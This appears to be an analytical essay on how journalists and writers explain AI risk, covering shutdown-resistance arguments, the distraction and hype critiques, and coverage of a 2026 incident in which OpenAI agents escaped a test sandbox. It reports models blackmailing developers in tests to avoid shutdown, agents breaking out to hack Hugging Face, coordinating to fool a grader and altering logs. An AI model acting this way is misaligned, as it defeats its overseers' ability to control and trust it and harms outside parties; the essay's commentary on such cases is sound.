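Most of the people who commented on these introductions already knew the argument and were guessing what a newcomer would make of it, so their comments are weaker evidence than newcomers' own opinions would be. In The Argument, Piper reviewed the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president. A typical commenter there had read Yudkowsky for almost 20 years and preferred Piper's account for friends who would find him off-putting.

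### Why an AI would resist being switched off

In Field's survey, 35 percent of the experts agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, so an introduction has to address that idea. MIRI and Linch address it very differently.

MIRI argues from an AI's goals, much as Omohundro did. Suppose an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person who gets in its way or tries to switch it off is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. The AI "doesn't need to have a self-preservation instinct", only enough capability and persistence to find a way round whatever would stop it. MIRI prepares readers for this with the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it and feels nothing about the opponent.

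Linch argues from models' behaviour, citing many tests in which almost all of the most advanced models would try to blackmail their developers to avoid being shut down. Linch expects AI systems to develop stronger "self-preservation and goal-preservation instincts" as they get better at pursuing goals.

Linch's version is easier to believe at first because it starts with something models have done. But they did it in tests, and readers may object to the word "instincts" that only animals have them, since evolution gave animals a fear of death. MIRI's version answers that objection and gives a reason to expect the same behaviour outside tests. It depends on the AI persistently pursuing one outcome over a long period, which MIRI defends by arguing that long, difficult tasks require it. An introduction could combine the two by giving MIRI's explanation first and then the tests as a sign that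 similar behaviour already occurs.

### The distraction charge

Some critics object to this whole kind of writing, however clear it is, because they think it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial to that effect. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender accuses the companies themselves of saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. (She also regards their warnings as a form of hype.)

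The critics disagree about which dangers deserve attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also warned policymakers against distraction, but the examples given of nearer dangers include cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, and not the environment or labour.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT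 had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than a catastrophe. Reading the existential headlines raised belief in a possible AI catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

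This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. But reading five headlines once is a poor substitute for reading a 5,000-word explainer or years of coverage. Ratings are also a poor measure of distraction, because a person can rate both dangers highly, while editors and parliaments have to divide limited space and time between them. Nature and the Lords were worried about public debate and policymakers, and the experiments did not study editors, legislators or funders.

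Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The paper's title states the finding more strongly, and a commentator went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments also suggest that a writer who wants to worry people would do better to start with immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, make a similar recommendation. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Piper thought a similar tactic was misleading when she wrote the 2018 article.

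The risk of human extinction from AI got the public's attention in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a resignation message. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. Piper had given Vox readers much the same information almost four years earlier.

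## Describing real AI incidents in plain English

In 2018, Piper had to use glitches in games to explain a possible disaster that nobody had seen. By the summer of 2026, writers had a real case to describe. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days.

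Readers of a thought experiment mostly doubt it could happen, while readers of a story about a real incident want to know how bad it was and whose fault it was. Writing about an incident takes less imagination but more care with evidence, most of which belongs to the company that had the accident. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026), who discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did. OpenAI also chose to let outside researchers in.

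Early reports gave different impressions of how serious the attack was. Perrigo called it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about. Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that researchers thought it "noisy, old-school, and stoppable". Both descriptions could be right, since a clumsy break-in is still alarming if no person ordered it. But someone who read only one article could easily misjudge how powerful the agents were.

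### Patel's civilizations

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the account that caused the biggest argument, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), on 29 August. He spent three days condensing two technical reports, a 38-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. He thought the reports made the story hard to follow and promised to tell it "in plain English".

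Patel divides the events into three secret "civilizations", each a large group of agents exchanging messages. Each rises after the last one falls, and the third takes over part of OpenAI. He compares the agent that starts the second group's message board to Philip of Macedon, and the one that takes over from it to Alexander the Great. This gives readers characters to follow and a sense that the stakes are rising. METR and Redwood had studied only the attack on Hugging Face, but Patel thought the later events inside OpenAI were more worrying, so he brought together material that the reports kept apart. He doesn't always write in plain English, and uses "pwned" and "trajectories" without explaining either.

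The essay spread widely. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, described critics rushing to attack it. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reported that one critical reply had 1.3 million views within days.

That reply came from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness. He called the essay "dangerously misleading" and went through its phrases one by one. Agents do not experience time, he wrote, or get excited, and they cannot die because they were never alive. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted most of the reply, including Seth's three reasons why the wording matters:

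- It distracts people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing.
- It may lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did.
- It encourages calls for AI rights, on the grounds that agents might suffer or die.

Marcus found the essay well written and compelling, but complained that Patel had mixed sound material with nonsense so thoroughly that readers could not separate them.

Patel answered in an addendum, which Wright quotes at length. He wrote that if he met an alien species behaving like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization. He also saw no point in avoiding words for intention and collaboration when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

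That is a fair defence of some of his vocabulary, such as "intention". But an agent can pursue a goal without feeling anything, so the defence does not justify writing about how the agents felt. "Civilization" is hard to defend too. Few readers would use the word for Patel's second one, which lasted from 7 to 12 July and whose roughly 1,200 members exchanged messages about how to pass a test.

Seth's complaint about distraction is weaker than it looks, because Patel does not hide the company's mistakes. He tells readers that OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, had trained them to keep trying, and "seems to have gotten lazy" about checking for cheating, though a reader may remember Alexander the Great better than any of this. Three weeks later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, readily blamed OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", as quoted by Yildirim (2026) in *Treasury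 Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*.

Seth's own description could also mislead people. He wrote that agents simply follow their code, much as water runs downhill. Someone who took this literally might conclude that a programmer at OpenAI had written the attack. The agents' behaviour came from training, not from engineers writing it out line by line, and the agents broke the instructions for the test.

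### "Giddy with excitement"

Patel writes that when other agents saw the first message on the board, they "became giddy with excitement", one of the phrases Seth objected to. A version without human terms might read, "When other agents read the message, they produced text full of capital letters and exclamation marks about having found one another."

The neutral version is slower to read and much easier to forget. It also gives readers less sense of what comes next. We expect excited people to drop what they are doing and follow up a discovery, and many of the agents did roughly that.

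But the neutral version describes the evidence investigators had, which was text. A model trained on human writing may well produce exclamation marks when it describes a discovery, whether or not it feels anything. Patel's phrase implies that the agents had feelings, and Seth insists that they had none, while the neutral version leaves the question open, as a news story probably should.

Patel could have cut "giddy with excitement" and readers would have lost almost nothing. The messages he quotes next already make the scene vivid, and one of them begins "OH MY GOD!"

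Other human words are harder to replace. Patel writes that the agents "naturally assumed" somebody would check for cheating, and Seth rejects that phrase too. A writer could say instead that the agents acted as if there were a checker and wrote about how to satisfy it, but this is longer and tells the reader almost the same thing. Readers need one version or the other to understand why the agents kept going when they already had the answers they needed.

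"Sacrifice" is a harder case. In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) explains that some agents came under pressure to try risky experiments that could spoil their own test results but would give the others information. A reader who sees only the word "sacrifice" will probably imagine something worse than a spoiled test result.

### Calmer accounts

Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, recommended Patel's essay as an "excellent write-up" and then told the story again in a few paragraphs, without civilizations or ancient kings. Mollick first explains why companies test AI systems on hacking at all and what a sandbox is, which helps a newcomer more than Philip of Macedon does. Mollick also points out the irony that the strict grader the agents were trying to fool did not exist. The agents in this version still "believed" things, "argued" and "became obsessed", so Seth could object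 to it as well. Mollick seems to have found it natural to use words for belief and purpose even in a calm account. (Mollick also called the METR and Redwood report "remarkably accessible", so not everyone thought it needed translating.)

Some people defend human terms as more accurate. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that treating agents as broadly human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as programs that echo their training data. Someone with the first view might have expected agents to cooperate, form a hierarchy and quarrel, whereas someone with the second needs a new explanation for each of these. Goedecke compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which nobody takes to mean that a company has feelings. The comparison works well for wanting and believing, but it doesn't justify "giddy", because people don't use giddiness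 to predict what a company will do.

Hurley found that people at the same company disagreed about whether to describe AI in human terms. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted safety researchers to drop words like "suicide", while her colleague Henry Shevlin warned that "insufficient anthropomorphism" makes people think the systems are more passive and stupid than they are. At OpenAI, Sam Altman calls the technology a tool, but a researcher known as Roon thinks picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future.

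Wright used "groupthink" and "altruism" in an earlier report while regularly telling readers that AI systems are not conscious. But *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) suggests that people respond to fluent machines as if somebody were there, even when they know better, because for most of human history only living beings could hold a fluent conversation. If so, a disclaimer will do little to offset the effect of describing an agent as excited in the next sentence. This is still a hypothesis, but an experimenter could test it by giving readers the same story with and without the disclaimer.

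### The charge of hype

Before the incident, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, had made the broader complaint that stories of AI doom are a clever form of advertising. As Horgan (2026) summarises their argument in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, such stories imply that the products have extraordinary powers and that their makers are "heroes out to save humanity". By this argument, a journalist who repeats the stories helps to sell AI, even without intending to.

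Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, similarly accuses reporters and commentators of accepting an account of the incident in which the agents were immensely powerful, when OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. The examples include Patel's civilizations, a commentator's "whole emergent AI society" and a congressman's "kamikaze agents". Higgins also describes an OpenAI manager telling a hacking conference that the incident was a "watershed moment for computer security". So OpenAI could present even an embarrassing failure as proof of its agents' abilities.

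METR and Redwood, which are not part of OpenAI, investigated and documented what the agents did, which rules out the suggestion that the company made the story up. Their findings also count against Higgins's statement that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do", because the test, as Mollick explains, was supposed to keep the agents apart.

The reply does not answer the other objections. Higgins notes that the METR investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI investigated itself. Without knowing how good the safeguards were, a reader cannot tell how much of the incident was due to capable agents and how much to careless engineers. METR's independence is also open to question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes it as having close ties to the industry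 it monitors. No investigation of July's events can establish that a later model will threaten humanity, the claim Bender and Hanna most object to.

Their claims about who benefits are weaker. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drew the lesson "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively", which does not present the companies as heroes. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls the September alarm "another cycle of hype and mania" but is pleased that it has lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate anyone but thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies.

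Karpf (2026) gives a better reason for doubt in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. Karpf accepts that the researchers who issue these warnings are sincere, but says their sincerity is no reason for the rest of us to believe them. A journalist who reports that many people inside the laboratories are frightened still has to show that they have good reason to be.

### Piper on the companies' plans

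Piper had left Vox for The Argument, an online magazine, when she published *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) on 8 September 2026. The explainer relies heavily on what people at the laboratories say. It begins with agents that hack other companies and alter their own logs. Piper says the laboratories nonetheless intend to supervise the next models less closely, because they want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI.

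Piper supports this with the companies' own statements. Anthropic writes that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", and OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that as systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret". Quoting the companies is a clever choice for readers who distrust her connections, since they can check the posts themselves.

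The quotations are good evidence of what the companies intend, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. The quotations also don't quite support the article's title. The companies plan to automate research, and Piper infers that people will lose control because there will be too few of them to watch so many AIs. That is reasonable, but none of the companies she quotes describes losing control as its aim. She also gets a date wrong, calling this the plan for "next spring" when March 2028 is a year later.

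Striking figures need more context too. Piper reports that the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but she does not give the starting share. It must have been 1 percent or less, since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so part of the increase reflects how little OpenAI was using before.

Piper explains recursive self-improvement by asking readers to imagine running research at an AI company in the near future. You are reading an AI's report on the next generation of models when another report arrives. Hundreds of thousands of agents are doing the research, in directions that human experts no longer understand. Each new model speeds up the work, until the reports come faster than you can read them. You read in a summary, written by an AI you are not sure you trust, that two years' work takes two weeks.

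The imagined office is much easier to believe than the biological weapon in Piper's 2018 article. People there lose control because they have too much to read, and most readers have had a job in which that happened. The scenario doesn't require anyone to build a malicious AI.

The scene shows what very fast progress would be like, but it gives no reason to expect progress that fast. Two years' work in two weeks is a speed-up of about 52 times. In November, Salvaggio described a METR estimate, in a report Anthropic had commissioned, that recent progress at Anthropic was twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of that speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence from the published version. The pace may keep rising, and Pachocki strongly expects that it could continue into recursive self-improvement. But for that, readers have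 to rely on forecasts from people who are selling AI, so Bender and Hanna's complaint has some force.

Piper openly calls for regulation. In her subtitle she proposes to "regulate the people spending billions to build a machine god", and she writes that if the public understood the plan, people would try to stop it. In 2018 she asked only for more research and tried to make the subject as unexciting as she could, but "machine god" is an exciting phrase. She has also come close to the simple story she warned about in 2019, with reckless companies as the culprits and regulation as the remedy. She might answer that the companies' plans have changed more than she has. In 2018 no laboratory could realistically promise to hand its research over to AI within two years.

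The same day, Bender and Hanna released *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in which they set out to expose the motives behind essays on superhuman AI by Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Piper reads such essays as statements of what companies are going to do. Both approaches make sense, because a company can exaggerate how close it is to a goal while spending billions to reach it.

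### Four questions from Thompson

Hours after Piper's article appeared, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off September's panic. The journalist Derek Thompson was in the middle of writing about the same subject. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, published two days later, sets out to answer four questions:

1. Why do people at the laboratories keep working on a technology they think could destroy the world?
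2. Are they right to be afraid, or have they misunderstood AI and China?
3. What is recursive self-improvement?
4. What should we do?

Piper's nine questions in 2018 began with what AI is. Thompson can skip that and start with the builders' motives, because by 2026 most readers have used a chatbot and many have heard its makers sound frightened. Thompson's second question also makes room for sceptics, whereas Piper argues for alarm throughout her 2026 article.

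Thompson points out that the people building AI sign letters asking the world to slow them down, then go back to work and build more powerful AI. He imagines a future species reading these letters the way investigators read the agents' messages, and concluding that the humans were "delusional, misaligned" and convinced they had no choice. It is a good joke, and it describes people as badly trained agents instead of describing machines in human terms.

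Thompson explains recursive self-improvement by picturing a chatbot as a person living inside the computer. First you ask this person questions, then you send them away to do long tasks, and eventually they learn to train better versions of themselves. Thompson presents this as a simple model of how most people already think about chatbots, though Seth would dislike it. A newcomer can follow it without knowing anything about research laboratories, but Piper's imagined office is better at showing why supervision would fail.

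Other writers also started from the fears of the people building AI. In August, Booth (2026) had already asked, in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, whether we should believe people in the industry who fear that progress will soon accelerate violently. Four days after Piper's article, Huo (2026) addressed much the same question for public radio in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*.

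By the end of the year, sceptics were also explaining recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio starts with I.J. Good's 1965 prediction of an "intelligence explosion", as Piper might have done, but then asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. In *Hyster-AI*, published on 2 December, Higgins (2026) dismisses the fear of AI escaping human control as having no basis in reality, but concedes that recursive self-improvement is concerning "on the face of it".

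Piper had meanwhile turned to what happens if AI goes well. In a November essay for The Argument, she imagined an economy a hundred or even a thousand times larger in which most people have little to look forward to. Hanania (2026) considers Piper a good journalist but found the essay annoying, and told readers in *Humans Were Never in Control* to "stop demanding the impossible".
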